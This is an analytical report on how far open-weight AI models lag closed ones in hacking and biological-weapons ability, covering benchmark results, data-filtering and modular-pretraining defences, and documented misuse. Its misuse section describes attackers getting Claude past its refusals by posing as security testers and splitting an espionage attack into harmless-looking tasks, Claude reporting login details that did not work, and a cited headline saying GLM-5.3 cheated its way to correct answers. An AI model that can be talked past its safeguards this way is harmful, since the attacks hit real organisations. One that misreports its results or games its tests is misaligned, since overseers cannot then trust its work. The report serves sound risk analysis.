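GLM-5.2 had caught up with the closed models of February, which predate Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. UK AISI cautioned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would make the same jump as those two, but the next test suggested that doing so might take them a while.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out between those dates. In The Last Ones, a multi-step attack test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, ahead of GLM-5.2 at step 11 but far behind the best American models, which averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models had finished six and seven.

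The institutes also used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University based on 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a known flaw and must turn it into the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit in stages, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice, which can give the attacker control of the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did not reach the final stage on any of the flaws, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20.

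These results were preliminary. Kimi K3's overall hacking score has a wide margin of error because it came from ExploitBench alone, while other models' scores drew on more tests. Small changes in the set-up can also affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in this assessment and 21% in the one CAISI completed two weeks earlier. That difference is much too small to explain the gap between Kimi K3 and the leading models.

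How far Kimi K3 trailed Mythos Preview depends on what counts as catching up. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in spring 2026, and Kimi K3 finished it once about three months later. If the standard is finishing most attempts, Kimi K3 had not caught up. An occasional success might be enough for an attacker who can try ten companies and needs to get into only one, but someone attacking a particular company needs a model that usually succeeds, because a failed attempt may alert the staff.

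### GLM-5.3

For about five weeks, open models seemed unable to match the spring jump in hacking ability, until Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company published the weights two weeks later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai had let the model practise finding flaws in controlled environments.

Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming known flaws, slightly above the 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, well below the 78.0% for Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen noted at the time that nobody had independently verified the results.

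Government testers later confirmed a large improvement. Fasano and colleagues report that a CAISI assessment published on 17 September ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. According to Tom's Hardware, CAISI also found that the model's ability to automate exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, was similar to that of Mythos. Japan's AI Safety Institute found at the end of October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

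Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance more than half the time. On 100 tasks from an internal Anthropic test, in which a model must take control of a running program, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 solved none of these tasks, and Tom's Hardware reports the same for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

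Four successes against none would be weak evidence on its own, but the ExploitBench result is much stronger because GLM-5.2 had not produced any full exploits when UK AISI and CAISI tested it in July. Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unreported flaws. In one session it found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. Human experts worked with the model, so this is evidence of what it can add to a skilled team, not of what a beginner could do with it.

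Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, a lag of four to five months that fits UK AISI's earlier estimate. GLM-5.3 showed that open models could follow a sudden jump in hacking ability after roughly the usual delay, but not that they were catching up faster. The same lag had more serious consequences this time because the ability to build complete exploits had spread.

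An open-weight model can match Mythos Preview and still trail the frontier. By July, the best American models were reaching the final stage on about half of ExploitBench's flaws, while GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of Anthropic's attempts. The testers used different set-ups, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but GLM-5.3 also trails Mythos 5 by a wide margin in Z.ai's own comparison.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines several hacking tests into an index. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scores as well on this index as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. The most likely reason for the disagreement with Anthropic is that GLM-5.3 is better at building exploits than at hacking in general. Z.ai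 had trained it on exactly this kind of work, and an index that averages many skills would give exploits less weight.

Longer attacks are a weak point for open-weight models. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios that required coordinating several dependent steps. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. Leading closed models had completed nine of ten and twelve of twelve scenarios in separate tests, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. Because the sets of scenarios differed, these figures can't be converted into a lag in months, but the choice of scenarios alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

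Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on finding flaws in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed code from memory. This may help an attacker whose target uses the same public software, but it would not help against a company's private code. Scores on well-known programs may therefore overstate what the model can do elsewhere.

In a November test by the Israeli security firm A Security, two open models matched or beat five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI at finding flaws in web applications. The firm built new applications with 14 flaws in each, so no model could have seen them in training, and used each model to power its attack software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run and GLM-5.3 found 86%. DeepSeek cost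 $0.81 per confirmed flaw, while the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85.

The lead is a single flaw, since 93% of 14 is 13 and 86% is 12. A Security did not test any of Anthropic's models, and its software may suit some models better than others. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which came first here, solved none of the tasks in Anthropic's harder test. An attacker may therefore face no lag for ordinary website flaws, but the lag was four to five months for a new exploit against a hardened browser and probably longer for an extended attack on a whole network.

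### Hacking compared with general ability

Open models' lag in hacking can differ from their lag in general ability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's overall ability resembled that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, six months earlier. The lag for hacking was four months. Kimi K3.1 Pro equalled Claude Fable 5.1's score after 64 days, which suggests a much shorter general lag for later models. The lag could be longer than that, because Fable 5.1 may not have been the first closed model to reach that score.

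Part of the difference comes from what developers train their models to do. Z.ai concentrates on programming, which overlaps heavily with hacking, while a company that concentrated on medicine would produce models with different strengths. An open model could therefore be far behind on a general index and still be good enough for a particular crime.

The measured gap also depends on the test. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 75% and GPT-5.5 at 81%. On PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished test, the scores were 42% and 78%. PortBench involves rewriting a program in another programming language, so it may be harder. But models may also have seen public problems or their solutions during training, and developers have a commercial reason to do well on them. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, whereas CAISI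 found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. A lag estimated from a developer's own figures is therefore likely to be too short.

### Why followers catch up

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is the most disputed explanation. It lets a developer skip much of the trial and error that went into building the stronger model.

The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 did so poorly on exploits. This is plausible because closed developers filter out many hacking requests, so a model that had learned from Claude or GPT would have had few good exploits to imitate. But a model would fail in the same way if its developer had never trained it to write exploits. Nobody can tell from test scores which explanation is right. Records from the closed developers' services would be better evidence, because distilling a large model takes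 an enormous number of queries.

*chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* disputes an April 2026 White House memorandum on distillation. It cites a private test in which Z.ai's GLM-5.1 did better than Opus 4.6. The test's ten scenarios were based on flaws the testers had found themselves, including a way to take over accounts at a large American bank. The post accepts that higher scores on public benchmarks would be consistent with the memorandum, but argues that nobody can prepare a model for flaws that are not public. Ten scenarios are few, and CAISI judged the later GLM-5.2 only about level with Opus 4.6. Still, if a model beats its supposed teacher on new problems, distillation cannot fully explain its ability.

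GLM-5.3 suggests another cause. It shares its base model with GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all of its gains to further training, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Much of that training was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training software strengthens whatever led to success. Hacking suits this method because a computer can check whether an exploit made the target run the attacker's code, so no human expert or stronger model has to grade it. Z.ai's ExploitBench score more than doubled in the two months between the launches of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

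This kind of progress is harder for a frontier developer to prevent. Anthropic can close accounts that it suspects of distillation, but it cannot stop Z.ai from training a model through practice on public software. Anyone with enough money and skill could also continue training a model whose weights are already public, so the lag measured on release day may shrink without another release.

Frontier developers still make the work easier for others by showing what is possible. Z.ai knew from April that a language model could build complete exploits, and public tests such as ExploitBench let any company measure its progress towards the same goal. Better software around a model can also help. In June, the security firm Aisle claimed that its system was outperforming Mythos in several tests (Axios, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026), although Aisle was advertising its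 own product.

Chips remain a constraint. Pukar Hamal, the chief executive of SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks the most advanced chips and the data to build a competitive frontier model. GLM-5.3 still trails the best closed models, which is consistent with his claim. Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computing because the model makes many attempts. Smuggling chips or renting processors abroad would ease this limit. But reusing a base model avoids the computing needed to pretrain a new one, so a chip shortage may slow the next big model more than improvements to the current one.

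The causes matter for deciding who is responsible. If open-weight developers depend mainly on distillation, they can hardly get ahead of the closed models they copy, and they would slow down if those models improved more slowly. If they improve mainly through practice, they could keep improving for some time without a stronger model to learn from. GLM-5.3 is good evidence that practice can produce a large gain quickly, but it doesn't show how far Z.ai could have got without the example of Mythos.

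### How much time defenders have

The preparation window, the part of the capability lag that defenders can use to fix weaknesses, is always shorter than the lag itself. Suppose an open model matches a closed one after five months. If a hospital's software supplier gets access to the closed model after two months, and the hospital needs another month to install the fixes, the supplier has two months to find and repair the flaws, but without access it has no window at all.

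Anthropic's partners had most of the four to five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 to prepare. Organisations outside the programme benefited only if a partner fixed software they used and they installed the update. Wider access or faster updates would have helped them more than a longer lag. Withholding a closed model from the public can keep it from attackers, but it also leaves many defenders unprepared when an open model is released.

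The next lag between closed and open-weight models has probably begun. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones in July. UK AISI then built a harder simulated network called Zero Energy, with endpoint protection and no attack route built in, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed on it every time. On 1 December, AISI announced that two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of the network in every run they completed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

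The result has important limits because UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no security staff to respond, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier starting point than intended. The network was also small and had none of the cloud services that most companies use. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not show that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

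Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, has said the company will probably have an open model to rival Anthropic's Fable before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 already beats Fable 5 at finding known flaws but trails it at exploiting them.

If the lag of four to seven months holds, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's November flagship, would appear between March and June 2027. It could come later, because the network attack is the kind of long task that open models have done worst on. It could also come sooner, because the older GPT-6 Astra solved the same network, at a typical cost of $429.

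## How much open-weight models help with biological weapons

If open-weight models trail the best closed models by a few months, software companies have time to fix flaws, but nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine that quickly. The lag in biology also seems to be short. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind on biology tasks as well as hacking, according to The Next Web. If the best closed models could help someone make a biological weapon, open-weight models may soon be able to do the same without filters or monitoring.

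It is harder to establish whether a model helps people make biological weapons than whether it helps them hack. Researchers can run an exploit against a test computer, but they cannot ask people to make a weapon. They rely mainly on written tests, expert judgement and laboratory trials with harmless materials, which often give conflicting results.

### What novices achieved with AI

A written test measures how accurately a model answers questions. How much the model helps also depends on the person using it, who has to ask the right question, notice wrong answers and do the work by hand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 80% of questions correctly, a novice asks the right question half the time, and the novice carries out correct instructions successfully 30% of the time. Then 12% of laboratory steps would succeed (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3). A new model that answered 95% of questions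 correctly would score 15 points higher on the test but raise the laboratory success rate only to about 14%.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. In summer 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The participants worked alone, using harmless materials, on five tasks that together stand in for producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

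Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). These numbers are too small to show that AI was useless, since two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher completion rate. The researchers calculated afterwards that if AI had doubled a novice's odds of completing the sequence, their trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

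The researchers combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the same ratio applied to someone with a 2% chance of success without AI, their chance with AI would be 2.8%, with an interval from 1.5% to 5.2%. The data are therefore consistent with AI slightly lowering the chance of success or more than doubling it. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, which is a reason to treat the estimate as suggestive.

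AI seems to have helped people get started. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the stage. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. If eight weeks was too short for most people to finish, a longer trial might have found a bigger difference in final results.

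Experts had expected AI to help much more. In a companion survey, biology specialists and people with good forecasting records predicted that 27% of participants would complete the core sequence with AI and 12% without it. They overestimated both groups, so they also underestimated how hard the work is for beginners.

Hong and colleagues offer several reasons why models that beat experts on written tests helped novices so little. Experts write the tests in technical language and can spot a bad answer, whereas a novice may not know what to ask next. In one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. The AI users made their first requests sooner than the other group but were no more likely to ask for the right things. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show physical technique. Participants may also have used the models badly.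 Four in ten never sent a model a picture, but in the one task where the researchers could check, people who used AI more did not do better.

The trial used closed models, but its results also bear on open-weight ones because the companies' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, were off. Participants therefore worked under conditions much like those of someone running an open model of the same ability. However, the models date from mid-2025, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that CAISI ranked level with a closed model from December 2025, was probably better than anything the participants used. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case.

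One of the trial's two funders, the Frontier Model Forum, represents large AI developers, which might prefer a finding that their models are harmless. The researchers say that the funders gave advice but had no authority over the design. The researchers also registered their main measure of success in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result later.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

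Novices using an unmodified model are one threat, but someone with the weights could also retrain the model for biology. OpenAI tested how capable this could make gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025, and described the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They then fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model as this attacker might, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, and training it further on biology problems with access to a web browser. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. This is a little worrying, because both are much easier than the specialised training, so a less skilled attacker could get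 a good part of the benefit.

OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with a version of o3, a closed model from earlier that year, that did not refuse. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On four outside tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the two models did about equally well. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" level, which in biology means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It concluded that gpt-oss was also below that level, even after retraining.

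The retrained gpt-oss generally did better than the three Chinese open-weight models, though often by small margins. OpenAI had not retrained those models or given them the same tools, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. Before retraining, another open model already scored as well or nearly as well on most of the tests. But OpenAI admits that its training data were limited and its tools simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did.

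OpenAI's o3 was already a dated benchmark when gpt-oss came out. Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Agent and treated it as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. Anthropic had adopted stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it "could not rule out" significant help to people with basic scientific training who wanted to make biological weapons.

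These decisions were precautions and do not prove that the models gave novices much uplift. Participants in Hong and colleagues' study used Claude Opus 4 and other models without classifiers, and most still failed. But the decisions do show that a reassuring comparison with o3 is weak evidence about later models. If biology skills have risen in step with general ability, GLM-5.2 has probably passed the level at which OpenAI began to treat its own models as "High". OpenAI's researchers had warned that even small open models might reach "High" if progress continued.

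Tests of open models from 2026 are less thorough. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4% and Claude Mythos Preview at 92.9%, which is well within the margin of error. So the open model is roughly as good at answering general science questions as a leading closed one. CAISI also tested sensitive biology questions, but measured whether a model would answer them, not how accurately. SaferAI's finding of a short lag is likewise based on tasks given to a model, not on work by people in a laboratory. None of these results show how much GLM-5.2 would help a novice, or what it could do after malicious fine-tuning.

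### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals would help an attacker much less if the model had never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues from EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford tested this by training several models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with material related to biological threats filtered out.

Their filter works in two stages. A simple program looks for terms from a list and accepts any document with too few of them, which covers more than 90% of the text. A small language model then reads the remaining documents and decides which ones to remove. Both stages together use less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and removed every document the list flagged, between 8% and 10% of the total.

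Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, about a hundredth of GLM-5.2's size. The team tested them on facts related to biological threats but not dangerous in themselves. A model could score 46% on the original multiple-choice test just by always picking the longest answer, so the team removed questions that other models could guess and also tried a harder format in which the model could not compare the answers. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores in other subjects, reading or common sense.

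The filtered models also resisted retraining much longer than models with other defences. They still showed substantial resistance after the team trained them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. By comparison, circuit breaking, a method that disrupts how a finished model processes dangerous topics, quickly stopped working even when the team retrained the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles.

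The attack's ten thousand steps took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, which would cost roughly $130 at the rental price of about $30 an hour for eight. Retraining a model the size of GLM-5.2 would cost far more, but a well-funded group could still afford it. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be the larger obstacle. The harmless substitute data they used, including its test questions, had cost over $200,000 to make, and an attacker would need real expertise to assemble more dangerous data.

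The main weakness of filtering is that a user can supply the missing knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a relevant scientific abstract, it answered questions about the subject well. An attacker could do the same by connecting the model to a search engine, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the information this way could also read it without the model, so the uplift may be limited. This argument is stronger for a simple fact than for a difficult paper that a novice would need explained.

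Combining filtering with circuit breaking partly closed this gap by making the models worse at using supplied passages. But every defence the team tried failed when they both retrained the model and gave it the relevant passage. The team also trained models on false information about biological threats, which sometimes raised the models' scores on the test.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is only weak evidence against thorough filtering, although it seems to contradict these results. OpenAI cut the amount of biology in several training datasets by about half, then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut this way. gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so the cut had no visible effect. This is probably because halving the material still leaves a lot of it. A subject that would have appeared a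 thousand times in the training data still appears five hundred times. OpenAI also used a filter for the most harmful content, but the comparison with o4-mini tested only the halving.

Casper and colleagues conclude that the results of filtering training data may depend on the method, and they criticize developers for rarely publishing enough detail to compare methods. They find that filtering works best when it covers a whole field of science, and that removing only a narrow topic does not give lasting protection. Filtering a whole field makes a model less useful to legitimate users, because the developer may have to remove a good deal of useful biology along with the dangerous part.

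It is also unclear whether the method works as well for the largest models. They might need stricter filtering because they learn more from each document, or they might piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless text. UK AISI nevertheless considers careful selection of training data one of the two most important ways to manage the risks of open-weight models, along with audits in which testers can modify the model. AISI staff helped write *Deep Ignorance*, so the institute's opinion is not independent support for the study. Still, no other safeguard for open weights has done as well as data filtering in published tests.

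### Knowledge that a developer can remove later

Filtering produces one model with fixed knowledge, so a vaccine laboratory that needs advanced virology would need a second model, and training a frontier model twice is extremely expensive. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a way to avoid the second training run. Most of them work at the research company AE Studio, and two are at Anthropic.

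Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method in which the developer adds a separate group of artificial neurons, called a module, for each sensitive subject. The model learns from ordinary text in the usual way, but when it trains on virology, the software freezes the general part and lets only the virology module change. The virology knowledge collects in that module, which the developer can later delete. With four modules, a single training run gives 16 possible versions of the model, since each module can be kept or deleted.

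In the researchers' tests, deleting a module removed about as much knowledge as never training on the subject, and did not reduce general performance. Restoring the knowledge by retraining on a small amount of harmful data was about as hard as in a model trained on filtered data. The researchers tested seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. In larger models, deleting a module had a larger effect, and the protection was relatively harder to get around.

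A company could use this method to publish a model without its virology module and offer the complete version only to laboratories it had vetted. Amodei mentioned the research in July as a promising way to make open weights safer. The developer would still have to keep the complete weights secure, because anyone who stole them would also get the virology module. Users could presumably also supply virology papers to the public version, just as they could with a filtered model.

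The evidence is preliminary. Anthropic has not used the method in any of its Claude models and is not sure it ever will. The researchers measured how well a model predicted the next piece of text on a subject, which only roughly indicates whether the model could help someone in practice. The largest model they tested was less than a hundredth the size of GLM-5.2.

### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

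Dangerous knowledge in biology consists largely of precise facts from a small, specialised literature. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why filtering it out of training data works. Filtering works much less well against general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, which a model can pick up from almost any text. Filtering out advanced virology also loses a company little business, because most customers don't need a model that knows it.

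Hacking draws on skills that make a model useful for ordinary programming. A programmer has to understand a flaw to repair it, and the same understanding helps an attacker exploit it. If a developer removed everything relevant to hacking, the model would be of little use to programmers. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate harmful abilities from useful ones when they are this closely connected.

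A model can also learn to hack through practice, as GLM-5.3 did, because a computer can quickly check each attempt. Checking laboratory work in biology takes longer because someone has to run the experiment, which may take days. An attacker who wanted to restore filtered knowledge of biology would therefore depend more on finding good written material.

The modular method is a partial exception, since cybersecurity was one of the four subjects that Roland and colleagues isolated. Removing that module made the model worse at predicting text about security. But a model that predicts such text poorly may still program well, and could learn to find flaws through practice. Anthropic accepts that some dangerous knowledge may be too mixed up with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

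### Whether attack outpaces defence

Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using "widely available materials". His concern depends on attack outpacing defence. In Anthropic's July statement, he gave Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to accelerate Covid-19 vaccines, as an example of slow defence.

Defence against biological weapons is slow. The first Covid-19 vaccines received American emergency-use approval exceptionally fast, within a year of the outbreak, but making and distributing enough doses took much longer. Unlike a software fix, a vaccine has to be safe for healthy people, and someone has to make and inject each dose.

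His claim about attack is less certain. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a working laboratory and a stock of materials, and 144 of the 153 failed to complete the core sequence. The tasks were easier than a real project, because the researchers separated the steps and simplified some of them. A real attacker would have to find equipment and materials without attracting attention, then make all the steps work together. Lack of hands-on skill was a serious barrier for novices with the AI models of mid-2025, even when they had the materials.

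An invented example illustrates how much knowledge alone could help an attacker. Suppose an attempt has five stages, and the attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each. The chance of completing all five is about 3%. If a model raises the chance to 90% at two stages where knowledge is the main difficulty, the overall chance rises to about 10%. It would rise to about 59% only if the model raised the chance to 90% at every stage, including those that depend on materials and hands-on skill. The increase from 3% to 10% is still alarming because a single success could cause a pandemic.

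In the same example, defenders could lower the risk without controlling any model. If suppliers made one of the necessary materials so hard to get that the chance of success at that stage fell from 50% to 5%, the overall chance would fall from 10% to 1%. Checking who orders synthetic DNA, and what they order, is one such defence, and it works equally well whether the attacker uses an open model, a closed one or none. When Amodei writes of "widely available materials", he assumes that such checks fail or that attackers can do without the materials they cover.

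A lack of hands-on skill may also become less of a barrier. Hong and colleagues expect people to get better at using AI, and caution that their results may not apply to models connected to tools that automate laboratory work. The trial also did not measure how much AI helps trained biologists, who need less help with the basics because they already have the practical skills and can recognise a bad answer. But a model might help them solve harder problems that they could not solve alone. Few of them are likely to want to cause a pandemic, though it would take only one. Some people may already be trying, since Anthropic has banned Claude users over possible biological weapons work.

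If models do become good enough to overcome these barriers, the lag between closed and open models will offer little protection. Suppose a vaccine programme takes two years and open-weight models trail closed ones by six months. Even if the programme began on the day a closed model gained the dangerous ability, attackers would have an open model for 18 months before the vaccine was ready. Defenders would also have to guess which virus to prepare for.

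Keeping dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models therefore matters more in biology than in hacking, where defenders can make better use of a few months' warning. A careful developer can filter dangerous biology out of its training data and still publish a good programming model. But this protection depends on every developer of a sufficiently capable open model doing the same, because an attacker can download an unfiltered one.

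## Which models attackers have been found using

Attackers can download an open-weight model and run it privately, but none of the best-documented misuse cases clearly involves this. Most of these cases concern hacking, and the models that appear most often are Anthropic's closed Claude and DeepSeek's open-weight models. People can also use DeepSeek's models through the company's hosted service, much as they use Claude, and the hacker did so in the DeepSeek case with the most detailed public evidence.

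### Misuse of closed models

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It had noticed the activity in mid-September and found that the group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A few of the attempts succeeded.

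The operators got past Claude's refusals by claiming to work for a security firm testing defences, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at a few decision points. Claude also reported obtaining login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the organisations affected. It published few technical details that other security teams could use to verify its findings.

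In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News reports that the company used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Much of the knowledge involved is also useful for vaccine research, and Anthropic did not claim that anyone had built a weapon or was close to building one.

Hackers also got help from OpenAI's ChatGPT in at least one attack. The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* reports that a Chinese start-up of about ten people that develops hacking software used it while attacking a Western think tank. After copying an employee's database of Signal messages, the hackers asked ChatGPT to help them build a module to decrypt it.

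### DeepSeek and the attacks in 14 countries

The best-known case involving an open-weight model is an espionage campaign that the security company CrowdStrike described at the end of October 2026. CrowdStrike attributes it to VAPOR PANDA, a group it links to China. The group used ARTEX, an open-source harness for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, ARTEX gives a language model a command line, a shared record of discoveries, and a planner that divides an intrusion among several agents. The user has to supply the model, and VAPOR PANDA mainly used DeepSeek, along with a second model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

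Over 11 days from 17 October, the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American defence firms. *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) reports that 140 targets were compromised. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) adds that this figure includes break-ins in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers took further action inside nine organisations, such as installing a backdoor. Nine is the safer figure for serious intrusions, although there may have been many more. These findings all come from CrowdStrike, and Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that neither CrowdStrike's report nor the news coverage Bot Mutiny relied on cites confirmation from a victim or a government.

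The model's main contribution was speed. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that a person at a keyboard typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, whereas ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Agents try many things that an expert would not bother with, so break-ins do not necessarily increase in proportion. A human operator still directed the agents in Chinese, for example telling them to find Windows machines without CrowdStrike's software.

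Other attackers use the same combination. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert issued on 13 November, says that various groups have attacked organisations with ARTEX since at least August. In one campaign, attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. CrowdStrike thinks a single person in China was probably responsible for those attacks, according to iTnews. The FBI also says that an attack on ConnectWise Cloud Backup gave access to the systems of more than 2,250 customers, though NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* describes these as attempted sign-ins. On the copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled, the most common models were Chinese, mainly DeepSeek's cheaper Flash models.

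TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, told The Straits Times that groups linked to the Chinese government had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. One group used DeepSeek to write exploit code and another used it to map a company's internet domains. A third attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a model that was probably DeepSeek. TeamT5 had not yet seen anyone use Kimi K3, a stronger open-weight model, and believed it was too expensive for hackers to run. This fits the idea that attackers look for a model that is good enough, and suggests that cost keeps some of them from using the most capable open models.

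### Hosted service or private copy

An attacker can use DeepSeek's models through the company's own service, through another company that hosts a copy, or on private machines. Only misuse through the last two depends on open release, because DeepSeek could have offered its own service without publishing any weights.

It is unclear whether VAPOR PANDA used a paid service or ran open models privately. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) refers to "DeepSeek and another commercial LLM", but "commercial" could mean a paid service or just a model made by a company. ARTEX works with any service that uses OpenAI's programming interface, which software for running open models privately commonly offers too.

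There is some reason to suspect that the group used a hosted service, because it would probably have cost less than renting processors. CrowdStrike found that ARTEX's planning agents processed about 1.4 billion input tokens in a single intrusion. That would cost about $17 at the price UK AISI calculated for DeepSeek V4-Pro, $1.19 per 100 million tokens. If all 200 targets had needed as many tokens, the total would be about $3,300. Renting eight H200 processors for the 11 days would cost about $7,900, at $30 an hour for all eight. The comparison is rough because prices differ between DeepSeek's models and a spy agency may own its machines. A state group may also care more about secrecy than about a few thousand dollars.

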